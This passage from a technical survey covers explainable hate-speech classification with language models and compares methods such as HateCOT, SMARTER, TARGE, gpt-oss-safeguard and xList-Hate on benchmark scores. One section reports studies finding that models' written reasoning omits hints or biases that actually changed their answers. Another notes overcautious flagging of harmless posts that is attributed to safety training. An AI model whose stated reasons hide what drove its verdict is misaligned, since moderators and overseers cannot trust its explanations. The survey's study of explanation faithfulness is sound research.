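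Models trained on HateCOT write an explanation before the label. Without any examples from the new dataset, the 13-billion-parameter Llama more than doubled its F1 on HateXplain and gained about 10% on the hate-group tweets. Two models with around a billion parameters showed no visible benefit, but HARE helped models of that size, perhaps because they only had to learn the label and didn't have to reason their way to it.

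Crowd workers compared explanations that three models wrote before and after training on HateCOT, judging 50 pairs for each model. They preferred the explanation written after training in 44 pairs for the weakest model, but in only 28 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama, close to the 25 expected by chance. Larger models apparently wrote acceptable explanations even before this training.

### SMARTER and explanations for the wrong label

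*SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) uses language models' tendency to argue for any label they are given to create training data. It starts with a model already trained on HateCOT and up to 256 labelled posts per class from the new dataset. The model explains why each post deserves its correct label, then why it deserves each wrong one. For the bike post, it would write one argument each for "hateful", "offensive" and "normal". Pairing the argument for the correct label with each of the others gives 200 pairs from 100 HateXplain posts.

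A method called direct preference optimization then trains the model to favour the right argument in each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × [(log p(g) − log p₀(g)) − (log p(b) − log p₀(b))])

In this loss, g is the argument for the right label and b is the argument for a wrong one. The model in training gives an argument probability p, and a copy from before this stage gives it probability p₀. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in p relative to p₀. At the start p and p₀ are equal, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1, the loss drops to 0.31 when log p(g) rises by 5 and log p(b) falls by 5.

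On HateXplain, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.52 after training on 256 explained posts per class. Starting from HateCOT raised this to 0.58, and learning from the pairs raised it to 0.64. The arguments in a pair support different labels, so the model may be learning mainly which label to avoid.

The next table compares HateCOT and SMARTER with models trained on every label in the dataset but no explanations. All figures are macro-F1 scores, and "few labels" means 256 posts per class. The last dataset sorts implicit hate into six types.

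| Test set | HateCOT, few labels | All labels (2024 paper) | SMARTER, few labels | All labels (2025 paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Hate-group tweets | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Types of implicit hate | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

HateCOT's most impressive gain, from 0.38 to 0.56, is over a weak baseline, COT-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters. When the researchers trained the same model on all the labels for the second paper, it scored 0.64, well above the version with explanations. Explanations with few labels beat a full set of labels in both papers only on the hate-group tweets. ModernBERT, a much smaller encoder that generates no text, reached 0.70 on HateXplain.

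The main benefit is therefore that a platform can add a new category with a few hundred labelled posts and also get written reasons. Nghiem and colleagues report needing 43% to 94% less training data, but that doesn't count the 52,137 HateCOT examples the models were first trained on. Their models also did better than GPT-5, which scored 0.56 on HateXplain without examples and 0.62 with 16.

Training on another model's explanations can also improve a classifier. Training COT-T5-XL on Llama's explanations for a further 128 posts per class raised its HateXplain score to 0.66, but training Llama on COT-T5-XL's explanations lowered Llama's score. Crowd workers had shown no clear preference between the two models' explanations of hateful or offensive posts. For normal posts, they preferred Llama's in 73 of 98 cases, so it may be harder to explain why a post is acceptable than why it is hateful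 or offensive.

### TARGE and explanations as an input

Unlike HARE, which writes its explanation after the label, *TARGE* (Hashir and colleagues, 2025) generates the explanation first and gives it to a separate classifier. Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, lists the words and phrases in a post that could indicate hate. One encoder converts the post into numbers, another converts the list, and a small network uses both sets of numbers to choose the label.

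| Test set | Encoder with the post only, accuracy | TARGE, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, Gab posts | 80.6% | 91.3% |
| HateXplain, tweets | 52.3% | 62.8% |
| ETHOS (YouTube and Reddit comments) | 80.4% | 87.1% |

The gains are large, but the HateXplain figures may be inflated. TARGE's accuracy on the full dataset is 77%, compared with about 70% for the BERT models that other researchers trained on human highlights. To catch invented explanations, TARGE compares Mistral's list with the words that human annotators highlighted, and prompts Mistral again until the two are similar enough. Hashir and colleagues acknowledge that new posts have no such highlights. If the test posts went through the same loop, the classifier received hints from the annotators that it would not have on a platform.

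ETHOS has no highlights that could leak, but its test set contains only about 125 comments, so the gain amounts to eight comments. F1 rose by just two points, and the baseline comes from another paper. TARGE's design is still useful for explanation because a moderator can see text that was given to the network. But the network also receives the post and could ignore the list.

### Judging a post against a written policy

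HateCOT's models take definitions of the labels as input, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a platform's whole policy. OpenAI developed gpt-oss-safeguard from an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. It trained that tool with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdicts under a policy matched those of human experts. Anyone can download the two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, which have 120 billion and 20 billion parameters.

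OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results for many kinds of harmful content, including hate. In the first test, a model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it was right under all of them.

| Model | Right on every policy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
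| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |

The test behind the 46% score is strict, because a model that was right 85% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 44% of the time. The extra training clearly helped with several policies at once but made less difference on the two public sets.

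Hate seems to be a relative weakness of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested safety models on harmful exchanges with AI systems, 100 for each type of harm. In the category "HS", presumably hate speech, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b detected 71% of the exchanges, compared with more than 90% in most other categories. Qwen3Guard, which has its own built-in categories, detected 85% of the HS exchanges in strict mode. These rates don't measure how many harmless exchanges a model flags, and strict mode probably flags more of them.

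The other limitation is the computing power these models need. OpenAI runs small classifiers first and uses Safety Reasoner only on the content they pick out, sometimes after the user has received a response. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some launches.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reports that judging 4,000 Bluesky posts with Google's Gemini 3.5 cost up to $49, or about 1.2 cents each. At that rate, judging the 1.14 billion posts the researchers collected over ten months would cost about $14 million. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, Gemini reached an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation, which wrongly flagged no posts but found only 12% of the violations. Only 27 posts in the sample (2.7%) broke a rule, so the comparison is based on a small number of violations.

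OpenAI says the reasoning is for developers to review, and recommends against using the models to talk to end users. It deliberately did not reward or penalize the content of the reasoning during training, and it warns that the text can contain hallucinations, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. A platform that copied the reasoning into a notice might tell the author of the bike post that they had broken a rule that isn't in its policy.

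Developers have since begun to make the reasoning optional. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model from the chip maker NVIDIA that lets users turn written reasoning on or off. With reasoning off, the model judges a text under a custom policy in about 33 milliseconds. The researchers recommend turning it on for audits and policy reviews.

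*Iris Content Guard* (2026) trains a model on a single policy, so the model needs no policy prompt, and it scores messages without writing out its reasoning. Both choices reduce compute enough for the model to score every message in a large log. However, it can't give moderators a reason for its decisions, and it has to be retrained whenever the policy changes.

### Whether reasoning before the label improves accuracy

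The most direct test is to have the same model judge the same posts with and without written reasoning.

| Source | Model and data | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, SBIC | 80.1% accuracy | 73.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, hate-group tweets | 73.6% accuracy | 74.0% |
| Nghiem and Daumé | Llama 2, four test sets | – | Better on two, worse on two |
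| Singh and colleagues | Nemotron 3.5, custom policies | F1 0.85 | F1 0.85 |

On SBIC, the accuracy and F1 of GPT-3.5 imply that reasoning led it to catch about 5 more offensive posts in every 100 and wrongly flag about 12 more harmless ones. Asking the model to explain whether a post is offensive may make it search for offensive content, which it will usually find if it searches long enough. For Llama 2, reasoning improved results on HateCheck and HateXplain but worsened them on the two datasets with implicit hate, where one might expect it to help most.

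Newer models don't reliably benefit from writing out their reasoning either. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for moderation under changing rules, tested GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-v3.1 with "thinking mode" on and off. Thinking lowered nearly all the main scores on one of its two tasks and helped slightly and inconsistently on the other. *GMP* hypothesizes that long reasoning draws the models away from the literal wording of the rules, and recommends switching thinking off for moderation based on explicit rules.

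What the model reasons about seems to matter more than whether it reasons. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, tested open models on 11,315 tweets. The policy was the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, which many governments use and which critics fault for its treatment of criticism of Israel. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt had mixed effects. The researchers then wrote out five steps:

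1. Break the post down to see how the author writes.
2. Look for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, quotation and news reporting.
3. Decide whether the author promotes antisemitism or raises awareness of it.
4. Compare the post with the definition and its examples.
5. Judge whether the author's attitude towards the Jewish community is favourable.

With these steps and a majority vote over 30 runs, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.57 for both the plain prompt and "step by step". A smaller Llama scored 0.13 higher than with "step by step" and almost stopped refusing to answer. The second, third and fifth steps helped most. Most models did slightly better without the fourth step, the only one that mentions the policy, although the prompt still included the definition. The useful steps resemble the questions a moderator would ask about context and intent.

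All these comparisons assume that the model gave its direct answer without first writing out any reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons nothing prevented the model from doing so. To force a direct answer, they wrote the beginning of the answer themselves and cut the model off after a few words. For the most accurate of 36 models, the gain from reasoning was 2.7 points when compared with answers the model was only asked to give directly, and 16.0 points when compared with forced ones.

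These weren't tests of hate speech, but the antisemitism study has the same problem, because even its plain prompt let models write freely before giving a label. Some findings of "no gain" may therefore come from comparing reasoning with reasoning. This doesn't explain the losses as easily, such as GPT-3.5's on SBIC, because if both answers involved some reasoning, asking for more still made the verdicts worse.

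### False alarms over single words

A model that writes out its reasoning can still flag a post because of a single word. Patel and colleagues read the tweets that every model had wrongly labeled antisemitic. Some contained a stereotyped or offensive term, while others quoted an antisemitic remark or reported on one. The models also flagged a typo that turned "likes" into a slur, and a person's name that resembles the same slur. Two Gemma models from Google flagged so many harmless posts that the researchers left both models out of most of the analysis.

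Kath and colleagues describe a comparison in which GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat labelled too many posts abusive, probably because safety training had made them cautious. Flan-T5 labelled too few. HARE trains Flan-T5 on GPT-3.5's explanations, so some of the added sensitivity may come from GPT-3.5's safety training.

A more detailed policy can improve a model's decisions. In the Bluesky study, models flagged the most posts when they had only the names and short descriptions of the labels. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. When two open models disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable, one tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions. A moderator could use that difference to find the rule in dispute. But the models never cited about half of the policy's 177 rules, and in the antisemitism study,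 adding examples to the definition lowered some models' scores unless the prompt also included instructions on what to look for.

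## Whether the written reasons are the model's reasons

A language model might explain that it flagged the bike post because the post accuses immigrants of theft, when it had reacted only to the word "immigrants". HARE's explanations come after the label, so they can't have influenced it. A model that reasons first uses its reasoning to choose a label, but the reasoning can leave out the factor that decided the choice.

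*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then picked A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning that defended A without mentioning the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) found the same problem in models trained to reason at length. The researchers added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

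### When there are no words to delete

Researchers test highlights by deleting the marked words and checking whether the classifier's score falls. A free-text explanation often doesn't point to particular words that could be deleted. For example, the word "theft" doesn't appear in the bike post, and the accusation comes from several phrases together. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) discuss the substitutes that researchers have tried in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*.

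One substitute is to edit the post, for example by changing "immigrants" to "students", and see whether the verdict changes as the explanation implies. Good edits are hard to produce because the parts of a sentence depend on each other, and researchers have mostly tried this on tasks with clear answers, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Another substitute is to give the model its own explanation and see whether it reaches the same label. But "the post accuses immigrants of theft" nearly states the label, so the model would probably repeat its verdict whatever had caused it the first time.

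Removing text to test a written reason is also less reliable when the model has several reasons. If a post contains both an insult and a threat, removing the insult may leave the verdict unchanged, even though the insult was one of the model's actual reasons.

Mothilal and colleagues also cite Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that such tests measure only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together. The imaginary classifier that responds only to "immigrants" would pass the test with an explanation about prejudice against immigrants, because it would stop flagging the bike post after the change to "students", as that explanation predicts. It would still flag the bakery post, so passing the test does not show that the explanation gives the classifier's actual reason.

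### Asking a model to stand by its reasons

Mothilal and colleagues therefore measure consistency directly. They treat an explanation as an argument, made up of a verdict and a numbered list of reasons, and ask the model about its own argument in three stages:

1. The model decides whether a text is toxic and lists reasons that don't repeat each other and together justify the decision.
2. It receives the text and its full list and says whether any further reason is required. One prompt asks about reasons found in the text, and another about outside information. The ideal answer to both is no.
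3. If the verdict was "toxic", the model receives one reason at a time and says whether it needs another. The ideal answer is no, because a single violation makes a text toxic. If the verdict was "not toxic", it receives the list with one reason missing. The ideal answer is yes, because every kind of harm has to be ruled out.

For the bike post, the reasons might be that it insults immigrants and that it implies they steal, and either should be enough. For the bakery post, the reasons might be that it contains no insult and that it contains no stereotype. Without the second reason, the post could still contain a stereotype, so the model's output should include a request for another reason.

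Six scores between 0 and 1 summarise the answers. All of them use the model's confidence in a sentence:

confidence = exp(Σ wᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave token i, and wᵢ is larger for tokens whose removal changes the sentence's meaning more. The weights sum to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.80.

The score for whether a single reason is enough, called reason sufficiency, is:

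reason sufficiency = d × confidence in the answer × (1 − I)

The factor d is 1 if the model's answer is that the reason is enough, 0.5 if the answer is doubtful and 0.1 if the answer is that the reason isn't enough. I is high when the model adds new reasons with high confidence. A model that accepts a reason with a confidence of 0.9 but adds others with an I of 0.4 scores 0.54. If it rejects the reason with the same confidence and I, it scores 0.05.

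The researchers tested three Llama models and Ministral 8B on 1,024 texts from each of five datasets: Civil Comments, HateXplain, RealToxicityPrompts, ToxiGen and a set of implicitly toxic replies. The table shows results averaged over the datasets. "Strength of support" combines confidence in the reasons with their similarity to the text.

| Model | Strength of support | Accepts one reason as enough (toxic) | Reason sufficiency | Asks for the missing reason (not toxic) | Reason necessity |
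|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.60 | 2% | 0.04 | 6% | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.56 | 77% | 0.36 | 22% | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.70 | 20% | 0.10 | 4% | 0.05 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.55 | 0% | 0.04 | 63% | 0.30 |

The largest Llama gave the strongest reasons and reaffirmed its full list for roughly 90% or more of posts, but it usually answered that no single reason was enough. The 8B Llama answered that single reasons were enough but often added more, which lowered its score. The 3B Llama and Ministral often repeated that the text was toxic instead of answering the question.

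Ministral's lead on necessity is misleading because the model generated requests for further reasons almost regardless of its verdict, and such a request is the ideal answer for harmless texts. The datasets were also mostly toxic by design, and Ministral's necessity score on HateXplain is based on only two posts.

The standard is also disputable. Suppose a model flags "Immigrants are parasites" for two reasons: the post targets immigrants, and it calls them parasites. A post needs both a protected target and an attack to be hateful under the policy that Calabrese and colleagues turned into slots. A model that treats neither reason as sufficient alone would be right under that policy, but it would score badly. Mothilal and colleagues use a broader idea of toxicity, which they don't explain to the model in their prompts.

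None of the six scores measures faithfulness. The later prompts start new conversations and give the model its label, so they test which arguments it accepts rather than what produced the label. The scores also don't check whether a reason is true. For example, Ministral labelled as non-toxic the statement that the notion of science as a male endeavour is scientifically sound, and one of its reasons was that the text doesn't generalise about people based on gender.

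### Scoring the parts of an explanation

Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, do include a test of what affects the model's verdict. Their score is the average of four parts:

| Part | What the explanation needs | What the part measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hate-type check | An explicit verdict | Completeness |
| Quotation faithfulness | A quotation that affects the verdict | Faithfulness of the quotation |
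| Target-group identification | A protected group from a chosen list | Completeness |
| Consistency check | A verdict that fits the quotation and the group | Agreement between the parts |

To measure quotation faithfulness, a program masks the quoted words and runs the model again. For a hateful verdict, the score is the change in the model's probability of hate. For a harmless verdict, the score is 1 minus that change, since the quoted words shouldn't matter much. An explanation that quotes nothing or the entire post gets 0.

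If masking "idiots" lowers the probability for the bike post from 0.91 to 0.60, quotation faithfulness is 0.31, which is above the 0.3 cutoff for the consistency check. With an explicit verdict and a named group, the total is (1 + 0.31 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.83.

The faulty classifier would do better on the test. Masking "immigrants" lowers its score by 0.83, so an explanation that quotes the word could reach 0.96. The explanation could claim anything about the word, even that it is an insult, because the test checks only the quotation and not the reason given with it.

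Hu and Lee scored explanations from seven models on six datasets. ToxiCN is in Chinese, KOLD is in Korean, and Latent Hatred is the collection by ElSherief and colleagues. The last column shows the average quotation faithfulness across the six datasets.

| Model | HateXplain | Latent Hatred | HASOC | HateCheck | ToxiCN | KOLD | Quotation faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
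| Qwen 7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA 8B | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

Nearly every explanation on the four English datasets stated a verdict, so the models barely differ on that measure. They differ much more on quotation faithfulness and on the consistency check, which partly depends on quotation faithfulness. On HateCheck, Mistral classified 85% of the posts correctly, but masking the words it quoted usually made little difference to its verdicts (0.16). Gemma 27B was slightly more accurate than Gemma 9B on average, but its verdicts depended less on the words it quoted.

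A model can get a high total without detecting hate well. When GPT-4o received two examples in its prompt, its explanations on HASOC scored 0.93, but the model's accuracy and F1 imply that it found only about 3% of the hateful posts. It called nearly everything harmless, and a harmless verdict gets credit when the quoted words have no effect.

The published formula for the consistency check also doesn't match the reported results. Under the formula, an explanation for a harmless verdict must not name a group. When given no examples, GPT-4o called about 86% of the HASOC posts harmless but named a group in 53% of its explanations. The consistency score could therefore be at most about 0.61, but the paper reports 0.95. The program must apply a different rule, so quotation faithfulness is easier to interpret than the total score.

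### Agreement with human judges

Three annotators judged whether each of 600 GPT-4o explanations quoted words that influenced the verdict and whether it named the right group. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.76 on quotations and 0.73 on groups. When Hu and Lee added the automatic scores as a fourth rater, agreement rose to 0.78 and 0.75, so the scores agreed well with the annotators' judgements.

Annotators' agreement with GPT-4o is useful evidence for target groups but shows less for quotations, because annotators can't see which words influenced GPT-4o and can judge only plausibility. The masking test is better evidence of faithfulness.

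When the model and the dataset disagreed, the annotators sided with the model 75% of the time if its explanation scored above 0.5, and with the dataset 77% of the time if it scored lower. One post in Latent Hatred reads "hate white people" but is labelled "non-hateful", an apparent mistake that a high-scoring explanation helped to expose. However, the annotators had read the explanations, and Wang and colleagues found that people's ratings move towards the conclusion of the explanation they read. The test would have been fairer if the annotators had seen only the posts.

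### A verdict computed from a checklist

A more direct solution is to compute the label from the explanation, as PLEAD already does with its slots. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) uses ten yes-or-no questions instead of slots, drawn from laws, platform policies and academic definitions. A language model answers each question without seeing the other answers, and it is never asked whether the post is hate speech. A decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no branches learned from labelled posts, then computes the label from the answers.

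The table gives reasonable answers for "Immigrants are parasites" and the order in which one published tree would use them. Girón and colleagues trained this tree on Mistral 24B's answers for posts in the Measuring Hate Speech dataset.

| Question, shortened | Answer | Order in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the post target people for a protected characteristic? | Yes | – |
| 2. Is it derogatory about them because of it? | Yes | – |
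| 3. Does it use a slur or a negative stereotype? | Yes | First |
| 4. Does it dehumanise a group or present it as a threat? | Yes | Fourth |
| 5. Does it blame a group for society's problems or for wrongdoing? | No | Fifth |
| 6. Does it call for excluding a group or denying it rights? | No | – |
| 7. Does it threaten a group or wish it harm? | No | Third |
| 8. Does it call for violence? | No | – |
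| 9. Is the author serious, and not quoting or joking? | Yes | Second |
| 10. Would a member of the group feel attacked? | Yes | – |

The verdict is "hateful". A notice to the post's author could truthfully give the five answers on this path as the basis for it, but not the other five, which had no effect. The verdict is uncertain, because only 60% of the training posts that followed this path had the label "hateful".

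A developer reading the path could also notice that it never uses question 1, about protected characteristics. If the model gave the same five answers for "Artists are parasites", the tree would label that hateful too, although the policy behind PLEAD allows it. Girón and colleagues report that question 1 has little influence in any of their trees, and suggest this is because posts with dehumanising language or threats nearly always have a protected target. That may be true of the training data, but it isn't a safe assumption for every new post.

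### How the checklist compares with ordinary classifiers

The researchers trained each system on one dataset, then tested it on posts from that dataset and four others. The table gives AUC scores.

| Training data and test | BERT, fine-tuned | Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned | Gemma 3 27B with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech, same dataset | 0.869 | 0.913 | 0.846 |
| Measuring Hate Speech, four others | 0.742 | 0.889 | 0.870 |
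| HateXplain, same dataset | 0.866 | 0.915 | 0.837 |
| HateXplain, four others | 0.688 | 0.864 | 0.883 |
| Stormfront, same dataset | 0.845 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| Stormfront, four others | 0.665 | 0.862 | 0.846 |

On new datasets, the checklist performs far better than BERT and close to a fine-tuned model of the same size. It beat fine-tuning on these datasets in 8 of 24 comparisons, which covered eight language models and three training sets. Girón and colleagues emphasise its robustness, measured as its score on new data divided by its score on the training dataset. The checklist's ratio is higher partly because its score on the training dataset is lower.

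The checklist also beat asking the same models directly for a verdict in 37 of 40 comparisons. For Gemma 27B on HateXplain, AUC rose from 0.605 to 0.802. The comparison isn't quite even, because the checklist prompts included worked examples and the tree learned from labelled posts, while the direct approach used neither worked examples nor labelled posts. The checklist also needs ten answers per post, which Gemma 27B produced in 2.7 seconds on one graphics card.

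### Adjectives as the explanation

Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, use graded scores instead of yes-or-no answers. Their system is a concept bottleneck model, which classifies an input using only its scores on concepts people can understand. The concepts are adjectives, such as "insulting", "prejudiced" and "conciliatory", that social scientists helped choose.

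For each adjective, the system asks Llama whether it describes the text. It doesn't sample an answer but records the probability that the reply begins with "yes", which makes the score repeatable. A small network then adjusts the list of scores v:

z = sigmoid(Wv) × v

The network multiplies each adjective's score by a separate number between 0 and 1. If "prejudiced" scores 0.90 for the bike post and the network multiplies it by 0.80, its adjusted score is 0.72. A second small network computes the label from all the adjusted scores, and the adjectives with the highest adjusted scores form the explanation.

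These are the macro-F1 scores with Llama 3.1, compared with a fine-tuned encoder and with GPT-4o given five labelled examples:

| Task | Adjective model | XLM-RoBERTa-large | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive German tweets | 0.781 | 0.786 | 0.854 |
| Open or covert trolling | 0.693 | 0.680 | 0.651 |
| Hate, counter speech or neutral | 0.581 | 0.572 | 0.390 |
| Type of counter speech | 0.630 | 0.746 | 0.763 |
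| Counter speech or not | 0.739 | 0.781 | 0.642 |
| Average | 0.685 | 0.713 | 0.660 |

The adjective model scores about three points lower on average than the encoder, mostly because of counter speech (replies that oppose hate). A version that also receives a representation of the text from XLM-RoBERTa-base, a smaller encoder, averages 0.696, but information can then reach the label without passing through the adjectives.

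In a small study, 15 of the researchers' colleagues each rated the top five adjectives for eight texts. Their ratings, which measure plausibility, were 42% relevant, 30% possibly relevant and 28% irrelevant.

This design allows a better test of faithfulness than free text does. The researchers shuffled one adjective's scores between texts and recomputed the labels, which didn't require deleting words or writing strange sentences. For the German tweets, shuffling "insulting" lowered macro-F1 by 0.037, while shuffling most other adjectives made almost no difference. Many adjectives overlap, so the model can lose "degrading" and still use "derogatory".

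The list of top adjectives is less exact than it appears, because the second network can treat a high score as evidence for or against a label and the list doesn't show which. "Exclusionary" is among the top ten adjectives for all three of the paper's main examples: an abusive insult, a neutral remark about a Chicago train line, and a comment from someone who enjoyed a film about Queen. Readers can't tell how the word affected each label. A decision tree doesn't have this problem, because its path leads to one verdict.

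### The opaque step that remains

Both systems show how the answers lead to the label, but a language model still produces the answers. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues state that they don't solve the opacity of language models. In one of their examples, the prompt asked only about the comment under review, but the adjectives "sexist" and "gender discriminatory" described the comment before it. The label computed from those adjectives could be right, but part of the explanation was about the wrong text.

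The checklist prompts ask for a short justification before each answer, so we can also ask whether each justification gives the model's actual reason. One post calls opponents of the police "lunatics" and asks whom they would want nearby if armed conservative Muslims attacked a pride parade. Mistral answered yes to question 3 and cited "lunatics" as an epithet, although the word refers to political opponents. The tree classified the post as hateful, but the human annotators had not. Girón and colleagues think the annotators were wrong, but a moderator can at least see from the path which answer to dispute. When a model refuses to answer or uses the wrong format, the system takes whichever of "yes" and "no" has the higher probability, and any justification the model wrote may not support that choice.

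A language model that reacts to the word "immigrants" could also answer the questions wrongly. It might find a negative stereotype in the bakery post, or score it as "prejudiced". The label would still follow from those answers. A moderator could spot the mistakes, as with a wrongly filled slot, but would not learn what caused them. To find the cause, a developer could treat each question as a separate classifier, replace "immigrants" with other words, and see which answers change.
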